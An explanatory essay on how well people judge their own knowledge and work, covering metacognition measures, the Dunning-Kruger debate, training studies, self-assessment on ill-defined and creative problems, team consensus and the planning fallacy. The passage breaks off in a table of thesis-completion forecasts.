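The usual ratio of meta-d′ to d′ doesn't work for open questions, where people supply their own answer, because there is no choice between two options from which to calculate d′. Cacioli (2026) explains the problem in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, a study of language models answering quiz questions. If researchers substitute "right" and "wrong" for the two options, d′ and meta-d′ both come from the same table of results, and the ratio is close to 1 however well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.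 Cacioli reported such ratios in an earlier version of the paper, then replaced them with one of Dayan's measures.

Ershadmanesh, Gholamzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognitive efficiency in learned value-based choice*, adapt the ratio to tasks in which people learn as they go, so the difficulty keeps changing. They use a person's confidence ratings to construct an imaginary decision-maker, then compare the quality of its choices with the quality of the person's. Rahnev's tests didn't cover this method or the information-based measures. Knecht, Franz and Meyen, in *Comparing M-Ratio to Information-Theoretic Measures of Metacognition*, have announced a plan to run the same tests on the information-based measures.

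### Choosing a measure outside the laboratory

Most of these measures suit experiments better than workplaces. Rahnev used only two-choice tasks because most of the 17 measures apply only to those. He recommends collecting at least 100 answers from each person, or 400 for comparing individuals, preferably all at one level of difficulty. An engineer who makes four comparable cost forecasts a year would need 25 years to reach 100, and her judgement would probably have changed by then. Software makes these limits easy to overlook. The Python package that *metasignal* (2026) describes will calculate many of the measures from any suitable table of answers, but its documentation includes a warning that ratios can become unstable in small samples.

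Every measure also needs an answer key and correct marking. The computer program that marked the answers in Cacioli's study at first missed 53 per cent of one model's correct answers, mostly because it failed to recognise a right answer inside a longer sentence. On those marks, the least accurate of the four models seemed to have the most informative confidence. After Cacioli corrected the marking, that model dropped to third. Marking will be harder for a project whose success is a matter of opinion than for quiz questions, because there may be no answer key.

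Overconfidence, calibration and the Brier score can be measured for any claim that turns out to be true or false, such as "this bridge will come in under budget", as long as the person states a probability. Ratings on a seven-point scale can show resolution, but they can't be used for these measures because nobody can say how often an answer rated five should be right.

| Question | Suitable measure | Main requirement |
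|---|---|---|
| Is this person too sure of themselves on average? | Overconfidence | Stated probabilities and known outcomes |
| When they say 80 per cent, are they right 80 per cent of the time? | Calibration curve or calibration error | Many answers at each level of confidence |
| Whose probabilities were better overall? | Brier score | The same questions for everyone |
| Which of this person's answers most need checking? | Area under the type 2 ROC curve, or gamma | Enough right and wrong answers to compare |
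| Is this person good at monitoring, given their skill? | Meta-d′/d′, with a second measure as a check | Two-choice questions of similar difficulty, and hundreds of answers |
| How informative is confidence on open questions? | Meta-I, as a share of the total uncertainty | Many answers and accurate marking |

Some kinds of self-judgement don't fit in the table. Katyal and Fleming point out that people hold broad beliefs about themselves, such as that they are good at physics, which develop over years and influence what they choose to attempt. People also judge their own emotions, and nobody else can observe the right answer. Katyal and Fleming worry that psychologists will neglect these judgements because confidence in single answers is much easier to measure.

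The choice of measure can also determine whether a training course appears to work. If a course makes students better at algebra, they will guess less often, and their gamma will probably rise even if they are no better at judging their own work. To show that the course improved their self-judgement, a researcher would have to find that their resolution rose by more than their improvement in algebra can explain.

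## How accurate are people on problems with known answers, and does training help?

People can usually tell their right answers from their wrong ones better than chance, but on many tests they are overconfident. The gap between their confidence and their accuracy depends on the questions and on whether the researcher asks them to judge each answer or their performance on the whole test.

Psychologists at York University in Toronto gave 136 students multiple-choice tests of general knowledge, financial calculation and probability. A typical financial question asked how many months someone would need to save $750 on a given income and budget. Each question had four options, and students rated their confidence in their answer from 25 per cent, for a guess, to 100 per cent.

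| Test | Average confidence | Share right | Overconfidence | Average gamma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 72% | 53% | 19 points | 0.35 |
| Financial calculation | 74% | 63% | 11 points | 0.43 |
| Probability | 75% | 59% | 16 points | 0.37 |

On each test, at least 113 of the 136 students were overconfident. The average gamma was about 0.4, which means that when a student got only one of two answers right, they were more confident in the right one about 70 per cent of the time. On tests this short, a few students should have had negative gammas by chance, but the lowest on every test was exactly zero. The researchers may have counted negative gammas as zero, which would make the average too high.

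Psychologists disagree about how much such figures reflect people's judgment and how much they reflect the choice of questions. Supporters of the "ecological" approach argue that people look badly calibrated because experimenters pick unusually deceptive questions, and that they would look better calibrated on a representative sample of everyday questions. Koriat (2018) argues that representative samples can also mislead, by making people look better than they are at telling right answers from wrong ones. People get most everyday questions right, so a representative sample contains few questions like the one about Australia's capital, where the most confident people tend to be wrong.

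### Trick questions and ordinary ones

In the first two studies of *Overconfidence in the Cognitive Reflection Test*, Mata (2023) gave students in Heidelberg a general-knowledge quiz and three trick questions like the bat-and-ball problem. The students got a similar share of each right, so difficulty can't explain the differences in confidence between the two.

The third study replaced the quiz with sums that have no tempting wrong answer. In one, people worked out the price of a piece of fruit from the price of a cake and the total price of both. The fourth study used 20 questions, each with a tricky and a straightforward version. For instance, people saw either "Which city is further north: Rome or New York?", where the answer is Rome, or the same question about Rio de Janeiro and New York. In all four studies, people rated their confidence from 1 to 9.

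| Study | Tricky, right | Tricky, wrong | Ordinary, right | Ordinary, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Open-ended quiz (59 people) | 8.49 | 6.82 | 7.11 | 4.35 |
| 2. Multiple-choice quiz (90) | 7.99 | 6.56 | 6.72 | 4.09 |
| 3. Sums (about 100) | 8.05 | 6.27 | 7.33 | 5.37 |
| 4. Two versions of each question (139) | 6.86 | 6.27 | 7.05 | 4.17 |

In the first two studies, people were as confident in their wrong answers to trick questions as in their right answers to general-knowledge questions, but in the other two they were clearly less confident in the wrong answers. People who fell for a trick question were still fairly confident in all four studies, with average ratings well above the middle of the scale.

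Right answers to trick questions had the highest ratings in the first three studies. Mata thinks this is because people who solve such a problem have usually noticed the tempting answer and seen why it is wrong, which reassures them. People who get it wrong often don't know there is another answer to consider. Mata cites experiments in which people became much less confident in a wrong answer after seeing the right one listed as an option, and somewhat less confident when asked what other people might answer. But the fourth study found no such boost for right answers, and some people think of the right answer first, so the explanation can't cover everyone.

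Mata concludes that resolution is worse on trick questions. The first two studies support this well. The third gives weaker support, because its key comparison could include only the 15 people who had given both right and wrong answers to both kinds of question. In the fourth, people got 84 per cent of the straightforward questions right but only 32 per cent of the trick questions. Wrong answers to the straightforward questions were therefore rare, and may have come mostly from people who knew they couldn't work out the answer.

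De Neys and colleagues found evidence in 2013 that people sense their mistakes. People who gave the wrong answer to the bat-and-ball problem were about 82 per cent confident in it, compared with 97 per cent for their answer to a version without the trap. Someone who is 82 per cent sure of an answer may have sensed a problem, but is unlikely to go back and check.

People can overestimate their total score on one test and underestimate it on another. In the first study, students thought they had solved 2.4 of the three trick questions when they had solved 1.9, but in the same session they thought they had 5.9 out of ten quiz answers right when they had 6.6. The second study had the same result. People often give lower estimates for a whole test than their ratings of single answers would imply, so whether they appear overconfident about general knowledge depends partly on how the researcher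 asks.

### Does good self-judgement carry over?

An engineer who judges her load calculations well might not judge her budgets as well. The York researchers tested whether this skill carries over between tasks by comparing each student's scores across the three tests and a fourth, on recognising emotions.

Students whose confidence was close to their success rate on one test tended to be well calibrated on the others too, with correlations of 0.49 between the two calculation tests, 0.34 between general knowledge and finance, and 0.22 between general knowledge and probability. The researchers attribute this to a general trait of confidence. Resolution showed no reliable correlation among the same three tests (−0.17, 0.08 and 0.16). Emotion recognition had the most distinctive results of the four tests.

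Noise could easily explain why the study found no link for resolution. Each student's gamma came from no more than 21 questions per test, and Rahnev's checks showed that measures of this kind are unstable even with 50. A correlation between two unstable scores will be close to zero even if the underlying abilities are related. Average confidence is stable with far fewer answers, so the study had a much better chance of detecting a general tendency in calibration.

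Experiments that collected better data did find a link between areas. When 181 people did four tasks involving memory for events, factual knowledge, visual perception and mental control, their efficiency (resolution adjusted for skill) correlated significantly between five of the six pairs of tasks. *Domain Generality in Metacognitive Ability* reports a preregistered study (one with predictions and analysis fixed in advance) that tested visual perception, memory and two kinds of general knowledge. Both bias and efficiency were correlated across areas, but the areas shared at most 15 to 20 per cent of the variation between people, a correlation of roughly 0.4. The weakest link was between the two knowledge tests, on nutrition and the world economy, although they had the same format and similar difficulty.

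The general tendency to be confident may have little to do with skill. In a set of studies with 1,293 people, psychologists used a task in which people's estimates of their own scores were unrelated to their actual scores. Some people still gave consistently higher estimates than others, and these estimates predicted a broad range of behaviour better than two more conventional tests of overconfidence did.

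If the engineer is generally too sure of herself, her colleagues can expect some overconfidence in both her budgets and her load calculations. But her skill at spotting which load calculations are wrong is weaker evidence that she will spot which budget lines are wrong.

### Are the least skilled the least aware?

In 1999 Justin Kruger and David Dunning reported that people who did worst on tests of humour, grammar and logic overestimated themselves the most, a pattern now called the Dunning-Kruger effect. On average, the bottom quarter ranked higher than only 12 per cent of the participants but thought they ranked higher than 62 per cent. The top quarter slightly underestimated their rank. Kruger and Dunning proposed that unskilled people often fail to notice their mistakes because recognising a wrong answer takes the same knowledge as answering correctly.

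In 2017, other psychologists found the same pattern with trick questions. They gave 183 people eight questions each online, then asked them how many they had got right.

| Number right | Average estimate compared with actual score |
|---|---|
| 0–2 | 3.4 times as high (4.8 against 1.4) |
| 3–4 | 1.7 times as high |
| 5–6 | 1.1 times as high |
| 7–8 | Slightly too low |

A second study, with 341 people, gave nearly identical results. People who did badly also overrated how analytical they were. Their answers to a questionnaire about whether they enjoy and are good at hard thinking correlated about as strongly with their estimated scores as with their actual scores.

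Trick questions may exaggerate the pattern. In another study of such questions, tempting wrong answers predicted low scorers' overestimation better than other mistakes did. Someone who gives the tempting answer to all eight questions has had eight answers come to mind easily, so research on fluency would lead us to expect a high estimate of their score.

### Could statistics alone produce the pattern?

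Joachim Krueger and Ross Mueller objected in 2002 that the pattern would appear even if everybody had equal insight. They attributed it partly to regression to the mean, the tendency for people who are extreme on one measure to be less extreme on another measure only loosely related to it. People's estimates are only loosely related to their scores, so both the lowest and the highest scorers will give estimates closer to the average than their scores are. Luck adds to this, because the bottom group includes people who had a bad day and whose estimates reflect how they usually do. Krueger and Mueller attributed the rest of the pattern to most people's belief that they are better than average, which raises everybody's estimate.

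A made-up example shows how the two combine. Suppose everyone estimates their own rank, on a scale from 0 to 100, by starting at 60 and adding one point for every five that their true rank is above 50, or subtracting one for every five below. Everyone also makes random errors of the same size, which cancel out in the averages.

| Quarter of the group | Average true rank | Average estimate | Error |
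|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 12.5 | 52.5 | +40 |
| Second | 37.5 | 57.5 | +20 |
| Third | 62.5 | 62.5 | 0 |
| Highest | 87.5 | 67.5 | −20 |

The lowest-scoring quarter misjudge themselves most and the highest-scoring quarter underestimate themselves, as in the real data, although everyone follows the same rule. The LessWrong post *You're probably overestimating how well you understand* cites simulations in which the website ClearerThinking found that these two assumptions are typically enough to reproduce the real results. ClearerThinking adds that guessing close to the average can be rational. A person who has little idea how they did on a test has no better guess.

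The psychologists who used trick questions replied that regression can't be the only explanation, because the lowest scorers were wrong by a factor of 3.4 and the highest by only 1.1. But a general tendency to guess high would produce that imbalance, and ratios make errors on low scores look bigger. The first study's published averages, spreads and correlation determine the straight line that best predicts people's estimates from their scores. That line predicts an average estimate of 4.9 for the lowest group and 6.4 for people who got seven right, and the actual averages were 4.8 and 6.4. Because the same line fits both groups almost perfectly, these figures aren't evidence that low scorers have less insight.

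In the second study, people who did better on a separate set of 16 reasoning problems overestimated their trick-question scores slightly less (a correlation of 0.15). Luck on one test doesn't carry over to another, so bad luck can't be the whole explanation either, and some of the pattern must reflect lasting differences between people. But the single rule also predicts this, since it makes estimates rise more slowly than skill.

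The explanations predict different results. If unskilled people have less insight, their estimates should be more scattered than those of skilled people with the same average error, or the relation between estimates and scores should be curved rather than straight. Gignac and Zajenkowski tested for both in 2020 with members of the general public and found much less evidence for the effect than Kruger and Dunning had. A year earlier, McIntosh and colleagues had studied movement and memory tasks and concluded that the pattern is real but that poor insight doesn't explain it.

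The strongest evidence on the other side comes from *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect supports insensitivity to evidence* (Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths, 2021), which compares two mathematical accounts. In both, people start with a belief about their own ability, get an uncertain impression of whether each answer was right, and combine the two by Bayes' theorem. In the first account, everybody's impressions are equally accurate, and low scorers overestimate themselves because they started with a favourable belief and their impressions weren't clear enough to change it. In the second, people with less skill have less accurate impressions.

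Either account can produce the familiar pattern, so Jansen and colleagues repeated two of Kruger and Dunning's studies, on grammar and logical reasoning, with about 4,000 people. The second account fitted the results better. Low scorers seemed less able to tell whether a given answer was right, as Kruger and Dunning had proposed. Prior beliefs still matter in this account. The team's earlier paper, *Modeling the Dunning-Kruger Effect*, attributed poor self-assessment both to those beliefs and to people's imperfect ability to check their own answers.

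Lucky guesses complicate this conclusion. Low scorers guess more, and Vuorre and Metcalfe showed that guessing alone can make weaker students look less aware of whether they are right. The apparent difference may therefore come from guessing rather than from a separate failing in how low scorers monitor themselves.

It is well established that people who score badly on a test tend to overestimate their scores. Most of this overestimation probably comes from a general tendency to guess high and close to the average. There is some evidence that low scorers also have poorer information about whether each answer is right, at least in grammar and logic. None of this supports the popular claim that incompetent people think they are better than experts. In the trick-question study, the people who scored lowest also gave the lowest estimates of their own scores.

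### Does training help?

The two explanations suggest different remedies. If people overestimate themselves because of their general beliefs, telling them how well they and others usually do should help. If they can't recognise a wrong answer, they need to learn more about the subject.

Janssen and Lazonder (2024), in *Meta-analysis of Interventions for Monitoring Accuracy in Problem Solving* (*Educational Psychology Review*), combined the results of 35 studies that tried to make students better at judging their own problem solving. The average benefit was small, at 0.25 standard deviations. If accuracy follows a bell curve, the average student who had the training would be more accurate than about 60 per cent of those who didn't, compared with 50 per cent if the training had no effect.

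The kind of training mattered. Three kinds improved accuracy:

- help with the problem-solving task as a whole
- teaching students about monitoring and how to judge their work
- giving them an external standard, such as a correct solution, to compare their work with.

Changing when students made their judgements made them less accurate, and this approach did significantly worse than all the others. This is surprising because people often predict their memory better after a delay. Delay probably helps there because trying to recall a word gives people a preview of the test. Waiting to judge a solution tells them nothing new about whether it is right, and they may have forgotten where they struggled.

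Some studies that gave students feedback on how accurate their answers and judgements had been found an improvement, and others found none. One reason may be that feedback on a finished problem doesn't show the student what to look for in the next one.

A correct solution gives more specific information, but students may need to be told how to use it. In *Improving (meta)comprehension*, Hepner, Oudman and colleagues (2024) studied students learning from texts. Seeing diagrams as model answers helped the students understand the texts. When they also had instructions for assessing their own work against the model answers, their decisions about what to study again better matched what they needed to study.

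### Why overconfidence is easier to reduce than resolution is to improve

In 2009, Prowse Turner and Thompson trained people to solve syllogisms, logic problems with two premises and a conclusion to judge. The training reduced overconfidence but didn't improve people's ability to spot their mistakes, which is called resolution.

This can happen because overconfidence is average confidence minus the percentage of answers that are correct. Suppose someone solves 10 of 20 syllogisms with an average confidence of 80 per cent, so they are overconfident by 30 points. After a logic course they solve 14 with the same average confidence, and their overconfidence falls to 10 points. They may not have changed how they judge their answers. If they were as sure of their wrong answers as of their right ones before the course, they could still be so after it.

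A warning can have a similar effect. If a teacher tells students that most people overestimate themselves, and each student then subtracts 15 points from every rating, their overconfidence falls but their gamma stays the same.

To improve resolution, a person needs a cue that differs between right and wrong answers, but wrong answers to syllogisms often provide no such cue. In the problem about artists, beekeepers and chemists, the misleading mental picture doesn't feel wrong. Training in logic may lead people to look for a second picture. If they find one that contradicts their answer, they will correct the answer rather than just trust it less. This improves their accuracy, but the errors they still miss may feel as right as before.

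Unchanged resolution is weaker evidence against training than it seems, because a good check removes the errors that would have been easiest to doubt. But it still limits how much a course can help. An engineer with forty calculations and time to recheck five needs to know which five to pick, and lowering her confidence in every one by 15 points would leave them in the same order.

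## What can you know about your own thinking when the problem is ill-defined?

An engineer who doubts a calculation can recheck it and find out whether her doubt was justified. The town library can't check its home delivery plan as a whole in this way, because nobody has defined what a correct plan would be. If a librarian is 80 per cent sure that the plan is good, there may be no fact that would show she is overconfident.

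### Is this the right problem?

An architect who starts to design a house has no definite test for the finished design either. Simon's *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* describes how the architect discovers the tests during the work. The client mentions the size of the family and a budget. Later, thinking about the heating reminds the architect that the house should stay at 70 degrees when it is 5 below zero outside, and this becomes a new requirement.

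At any moment, then, the architect is working on something fairly well structured, such as choosing a heating system, while the whole job remains ill structured. The architect's confidence will usually be about the task at hand. The architect could be rightly confident about the heating, the roof and the stairs and still end up with a bad house, because the parts affect each other. Simon warns that people who solve problems one at a time tend to neglect those links. The architect can forget the reasons for an earlier decision and undo it with a later one, and some requirements may never come to mind.

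Organisations can partly guard against this. Simon quotes a 1923 account of how the British navy designed a battleship, in which some fourteen departments helped settle the details. Late in the process, the departments usually found that their requirements overlapped and the ship couldn't satisfy them all, so they met to agree on the least harmful compromises.

Anyone monitoring an ill-defined project therefore has to ask whether they are still working on the right problem, as well as how the work is going. Simon thought ordinary problem-solving methods could cope with this, because he believed ill-structured problems differ from puzzles only in degree. In *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning*, Rittel and Webber (1973) took the opposite view of social policy problems, which they called "wicked". They argued that nobody can describe such problems definitively, and that a society whose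 members want different things has no undisputed public good to test a policy against.

Both views apply to the library. More work on the plan will reveal missing requirements, as Simon describes, but it won't produce agreement about whose needs come first.

### Thinking about what anyone could know

In 1983 the psychologist Karen Kitchener argued that people need a third level of thinking for problems on which evidence and opinion conflict. Her first two levels, cognition and metacognition, roughly match the object level and the meta level. At the third, which she called epistemic cognition, people think about the limits of knowledge, how certain it can be, and what counts as knowing something.

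For the library, working out a delivery route is cognition. Noticing that the route still looks wrong after three attempts is metacognition. Epistemic cognition is asking whether anyone could know, before the service starts, how many people will use it. If a survey could settle the question, the library should run one, but if only a trial could, more planning won't help.

In *Reflective Judgment*, King and Kitchener (2004) draw on 25 years of research in which they asked people about disputed questions, such as who built the pyramids. They sort the answers into seven stages. In the first three, people assume every question has a certain answer, usually one an authority can supply. In the fourth and fifth, they accept uncertainty and see that evidence matters, but connect it only loosely to their conclusions. One person at the fourth stage, which is typical of college students, said two opposing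 views were "the same as far as accuracy". In the last two stages, people weigh the evidence and call one view more reasonable than another. One person said it was "very far along the continuum of what is probable" that the Egyptians built the pyramids.

Someone at an early stage can make mistakes that a calibration score would miss. A librarian who thinks every question can be answered with certainty might look for the expert who knows the correct delivery service. One who thinks all views are equally accurate might treat January volunteer turnout as a matter of opinion, even though a trial would show whether volunteers turn up.

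The interviews show how people justify their views, but not whether those views are right. Following people over time can show that they pass through the stages in order, though that wouldn't prove the last stage is the best. Deferring to an authority is often sensible for someone who can't assess the evidence.

Some evidence suggests that beliefs about knowledge matter more for ill-defined problems. Schraw and colleagues found that people's beliefs about knowledge were related to their success on ill-defined problems but not on well-defined ones, and that success on one kind of problem was unrelated to success on the other. However, imprecise tests can make related skills look unrelated, as may have happened with the York students' resolution scores.

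### What "knowing what you know" can mean

The phrase can mean at least three things in a project like the library's.

The librarian may be calibrated on the parts of the plan that somebody can check, such as whether the van will cost less than £15,000. The usual measures apply to these forecasts if she makes enough of them.

Someone working on an ill-defined problem may be able to tell the stronger parts of her work from the weaker ones. This is like resolution, the ability to tell your right answers from your wrong ones, except that the parts don't have to be right or wrong. She might think her staffing plan is better than her publicity plan, and experienced colleagues might agree. Her judgment is then scored against their opinion instead of an answer key, so any bias they share will affect her score.

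She may also know which questions have no settled answer. Some are open because nobody has the facts yet, such as how many people will join. Others are questions of value and would stay open even with all the facts, such as whether it is better to serve 300 readers who enjoy the convenience or 30 who would otherwise see nobody all week. If she confuses the two kinds, she may commission surveys that can't settle a question of value, or the committee may vote on something it could have measured.

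People can have one of these kinds of self-knowledge without the others. For example, someone who is excellent at forecasting van prices may never ask whether the service is worth having.

### If you know something, do you know that you know it?

According to the KK principle in philosophy, anyone who knows something also knows that they know it, or could work it out by reflecting. Jaakko Hintikka defended a version of this principle in *Knowledge and Belief* (1962). If it is true, a careful enough librarian could go through her beliefs and pick out the ones that amount to knowledge.

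One objection is that a nervous examinee may know a date while believing he is only guessing. A defender can reply that someone who thinks he is guessing doesn't really know. Timothy Williamson's objection in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), which doesn't depend on nerves, concerns someone who sees a distant tree and can judge its height only roughly. Suppose the tree is 2,000 centimetres tall.

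1. The observer can't distinguish heights one centimetre apart, and he knows this. So he knows that if the tree were 11 centimetres tall, he wouldn't know that it wasn't 10. The same goes for every other pair of neighbouring heights.
2. He plainly knows that the tree isn't 10 centimetres tall.
3. By the KK principle, he knows that he knows this.
4. He can now work out that the tree isn't 11 centimetres tall, because if it were, he wouldn't know that it wasn't 10. He has deduced this from things he knows, so he knows it too.
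5. The same reasoning takes him from 11 to 12, and eventually to the conclusion that the tree isn't 2,000 centimetres tall. But it is.

At least one premise of the argument must be false, and Williamson rejects the principle. In his view, knowledge requires a margin for error, and knowing that one knows requires a wider margin. Defenders of the principle can instead reject the first step and hold that, for some pair of neighbouring heights, the observer can rule out one but not the other. They can also doubt that the observer still has knowledge after nearly 2,000 steps of deduction.

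If Williamson is right, the librarian may know that enough volunteers will come forward but be unable to tell by reflection that she knows it. Research on cues gives her a more ordinary reason to be cautious about judging what she knows, since people make that judgement partly by how easily something comes to mind. She can still say she is 80 per cent sure, because that doesn't require her to divide her beliefs into known and unknown.

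### How well do people judge their own ideas?

To study how people judge their own performance on tasks without right answers, researchers need a substitute for correctness. Much of this work concerns creative ideas. *Creative metacognition in design thinking* (2023) cites the view of John Arnold, an early teacher of design at Stanford, that a creative problem has an endless range of solutions, so someone can always find a worse one or, with more effort, a better one. No solution can therefore be given full marks.

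Sidi, Torgovitsky and colleagues (2020), in *You may be more original than you think*, measured originality by rarity. They asked people to list uses for household objects such as a bucket or a shoelace, and to estimate what percentage of the other participants had thought of each use. In three experiments, people consistently underrated the originality of their ideas, though they realised that their later ideas tended to be more original than their first ones.

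*You May Be More Original Than You Think*, one researcher's account in INSEAD Knowledge, describes the experiments. The first had only 61 participants. In the second, with 101, some people heard that the average person listed two uses and others heard that it was six. Those who heard six produced more ideas and more original ones, but didn't give themselves credit for the improvement. In the third, with 96, false feedback during practice changed how original people thought they were without changing their ideas. Even those who had heard that they were highly original underrated themselves.

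The researchers' explanation is that people assume others think as they do. This is plausible, but none of the experiments tested it by changing that assumption. The 0-to-100 scale may also have contributed. In a later experiment of the same kind, the average idea had occurred to about a fifth of the participants. When the true figure is that low, someone who is unsure has more room to guess too high than too low.

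That later experiment comes from *The Role of Semantic Associations as a Metacognitive Cue*, in which Kenett, Gooz and Ackerman (2023) investigated which cues people use to judge originality. They reanalysed two of the earlier experiments and ran the new one with 252 people. They used large collections of text to calculate how distant in meaning each suggested use was from the object. More distant ideas tended to be rarer, but people gave distance too little weight. In the new experiment, people also gave too much weight to how late an idea had come. An idea can still be rare without being distant. Only 1 per cent of people in an earlier experiment thought of using a bucket as a shovel, although the two are close in meaning.

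People may be even worse at predicting their originality before they have any ideas. Sun, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognitive Prediction of Creative Performance in Divergent Thinking*, asked 32 students to rank ten objects by how well they expected to do on each, then gave them two minutes per object to think of unusual uses. The rankings predicted the number of ideas (an average gamma of 0.19) and their variety (0.14) slightly better than chance. The average for originality was −0.12, not reliably different from zero. But the students gave only one overall ranking, so they may have been predicting how many ideas they would have rather than how original they would be.

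People overrated themselves against a different standard. In a Slovak thesis on metacognition in creative problem solving (Urban, 2024, *Úloha metakognície pri kreatívnom riešení problémov*), 385 psychology students listed unusual uses for a paper clip and suggested ways to make a soft toy more fun to play with. Experts scored the number, variety and detail of the ideas, but not their originality. The students rated their own creativity out of 100 and guessed how many of 100 ordinary people would do better. Compared with their actual rank in the group, they overrated themselves by 4 to 5 points in the rating and 11 to 16 points in the guess.

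This is consistent with the research on rarity. Someone can believe many people would think of using a bucket as a stool and still believe their own list is better than most people's. The students were also comparing themselves with ordinary people, while the thesis ranked them against one another. If psychology students are better than most people at such tasks, some of those who seemed to overrate themselves were right.

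Urban concludes that accurate self-monitoring is necessary for high creative performance. Students who judged themselves more accurately on one task did slightly better on the other, with correlations between 0.1 and 0.3. But performance on the toy task was highest among students who underrated themselves on the paper-clip task by 23 to 25 points.

Much of that pattern could be a statistical artifact. Urban measured bias by subtracting a student's rank from their self-rating, and students who ranked high on one task tended to rank high on the other. Good performers would therefore seem to underrate themselves even if everyone rated themselves at random. The claim that the least creative people overrate themselves most has a similar weakness. *No strong support for a Dunning–Kruger effect in creativity* reports that the evidence for it depends on the statistical method.

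Another study in Urban's thesis used statistical and qualitative methods to compare successful and unsuccessful students in academic writing, a task closer to a real project. The thesis concludes that more complex tasks require more monitoring skill. But an essay has no answer key either, so someone has to judge which essays succeeded.

When a problem is ill-defined, independent judges can rate the proposed solutions. *Metacognitive Feelings as a Source of Information for the Creative Process* describes research in which people proposed solutions to marketing problems. In one study, people who found it easier to produce ideas overrated them more relative to the judges' ratings. Those who overrated their ideas were also worse at choosing among them.

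Researchers can also ask people to rate their ideas again later. *The Aha! Glow* (McGuinness, Schooler and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed diaries kept by 53 professional writers and 45 physicists. Each evening for two weeks, participants reported their most creative idea of the day, rated how creative it was and noted whether it had come with an "aha" feeling. Six months later they rated the ideas again. The writers rated their "aha" ideas lower than they had at first, whereas the physicists rated theirs as high as before, or higher.

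McGuinness and colleagues suggest that a sudden feeling of insight is more trustworthy when the problem has a definite solution, because people can compare an idea with what they already know. But the writers and physicists also differed in other ways, including age: the writers were about 50 on average and the physicists 35. Participants rated their own ideas both times, so a writer who had abandoned an idea may have rated it lower partly for that reason.

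Each substitute for correctness leaves something out:

| Standard | What it leaves out |
|---|---|
| Expert ratings | Needs and tastes that the experts don't share with the people who will use the result |
| Rarity | Whether the idea is useful. The figure also depends on who else took part and how finely the researchers sorted the ideas |
| Consensus | The possibility that most people share a mistake |
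| Later outcome | Luck, changes of goal and how the rejected options would have turned out |

Rarity and consensus even conflict, because an idea that most people share scores badly on one and well on the other.

### When a team agrees

Teams working on ill-defined problems often have little except consensus to judge by. In *Progressing the Development of a Collaborative Metareasoning Framework*, Richardson and Ball (2024) distinguish between people's assessments of their own performance (self-monitoring), their colleagues' performance (other monitoring) and the team's performance (joint monitoring). For example, a librarian might feel unsure about the budget, notice that the driver keeps saying "maybe" about the timetable, and share the general view that the meeting is going well.

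That general view may have little to do with the plan. People find it easier to work with colleagues they know and like, whether or not the work is any good. Richardson and Ball suggest that this ease may affect how much progress a team thinks it is making, and so encourage it to carry on as before.

Shared language can be misleading in the same way. In an experiment by Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs, one person described figures for another to identify. The pair first described one figure at length, as someone ice skating with two arms out in front, and ended up calling it just "the ice skater". The short name worked because they understood each other. Members of a project team may understand each other equally well when they talk about a "successful launch", but that is no evidence that the launch will succeed.

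Agreement is stronger evidence when people reached their views separately. Suppose two colleagues are each right 80 per cent of the time on yes-or-no questions. If their errors are independent, they will both be right 64 per cent of the time and both wrong 4 per cent of the time. When they agree, the chance that they are right is therefore 64 ÷ 68, or 94 per cent. If one of them adopts the other's view, that chance stays at 80 per cent. Writing down estimates before a meeting helps keep people's views separate, although colleagues with the same training may still make the same mistakes.

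Disagreement may be useful. Richardson and Ball describe a study of engineering design teams by Paletz and colleagues (2017). After brief disagreements, members of successful teams expressed less uncertainty, while members of unsuccessful teams expressed more. In a Lego-building study by Bjørndahl and colleagues (2015), groups that questioned and negotiated ideas built more innovative models than groups that relied on praise. Other research found that when designers sounded uncertain, they were more likely to revise their understanding of the problem along with their solution. These results don't show that disagreement or doubt caused the success, because a team with a good design may find its arguments easier to settle.

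### Will this new service succeed?

Suppose that a councillor asks the library's planners whether the home delivery service will succeed, and they say that they are fairly confident. Nobody could show that answer to be right or wrong. The planners can make it more useful in five steps:

1. Each planner says what they would count as success.
2. Together they turn those answers into claims that will be clearly true or false on a stated date, and name the record that will settle each one.
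3. Each planner writes down a probability for every claim before hearing anyone else's.
4. They look for links between the claims and make forecasts about those as well.
5. They list what the claims leave out.

One planner's forecasts might look like this:

| Claim | Date | Record | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 200 people have joined | 6 months after launch | Membership list | 70% |
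| The average delivery has cost £6 or less | 12 months | Accounts | 60% |
| At least half of those who joined in the first 3 months are still borrowing | 12 months | Loan records | 50% |
| All three of these claims have come true | 12 months | All of the above | 30% |

Her probabilities show that she thinks the plan is weakest at keeping its readers. The last claim needs its own estimate because the others affect each other. If they were independent, the chance that all three would come true would be 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 21 per cent. But a long membership list might make deliveries cheaper, because the van could make more stops on each trip, or it might overload the volunteers and drive readers away. Depending on these links, the chance of all three could be anywhere from 0 to 50 per cent, even with the same separate probabilities. A planner who considers only one claim at a time makes the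 mistake that Simon warned architects about.

The wording also needs care, because if anyone can join, the 200 members may include many people who just prefer not to walk to the library. The planners could count only people who say they can't leave home, but would then have to take people's word for it.

The goal may also change during the work. If the service switches to care homes in its fourth month, the planners should still score the old claims, then add new ones and record the date and reason for the change. Otherwise they could redefine success after seeing the results. They can even forecast gaps in the plan, such as "within six months we will have added a requirement that nobody has mentioned today". If such forecasts keep coming true, the problem is less settled than the plan suggests.

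Four linked outcomes are far too few to show whether a planner is calibrated. The library would need to keep the same kind of record for many projects to find out.

Part of the councillor's question would remain open even if 200 people joined, because the membership list won't show how many of them would otherwise have got books from a neighbour. The library could get a partial answer by starting in one district and comparing it with a similar one. But no trial can decide whether the library should try to reach more readers or lonelier ones. The planners can check that they have consulted housebound people and considered the best case for each aim, and say openly which aim they chose. But if they gave a probability that they had chosen correctly, nobody could score it.

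## How well do people judge the risks of their own projects?

People usually underestimate how long their own projects will take, even when they know that similar ones ran late. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named this the planning fallacy in 1979. Researchers can compare these forecasts with the actual finishing dates, even for projects that have no correct solution.

### Predicted and actual finishing dates

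Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, telephoned 37 psychology students who were finishing an honours thesis at a Canadian university. Each student estimated when they would hand it in, then gave a date for if everything went as well as it could and another for if everything went as badly as it could. The course coordinator recorded when the theses arrived.

| Forecast | Average days predicted | Average days taken | Share who finished in time |
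|---|---|---|---|
| Everything goes well | 27.4 | 55.5 | 10.8% |
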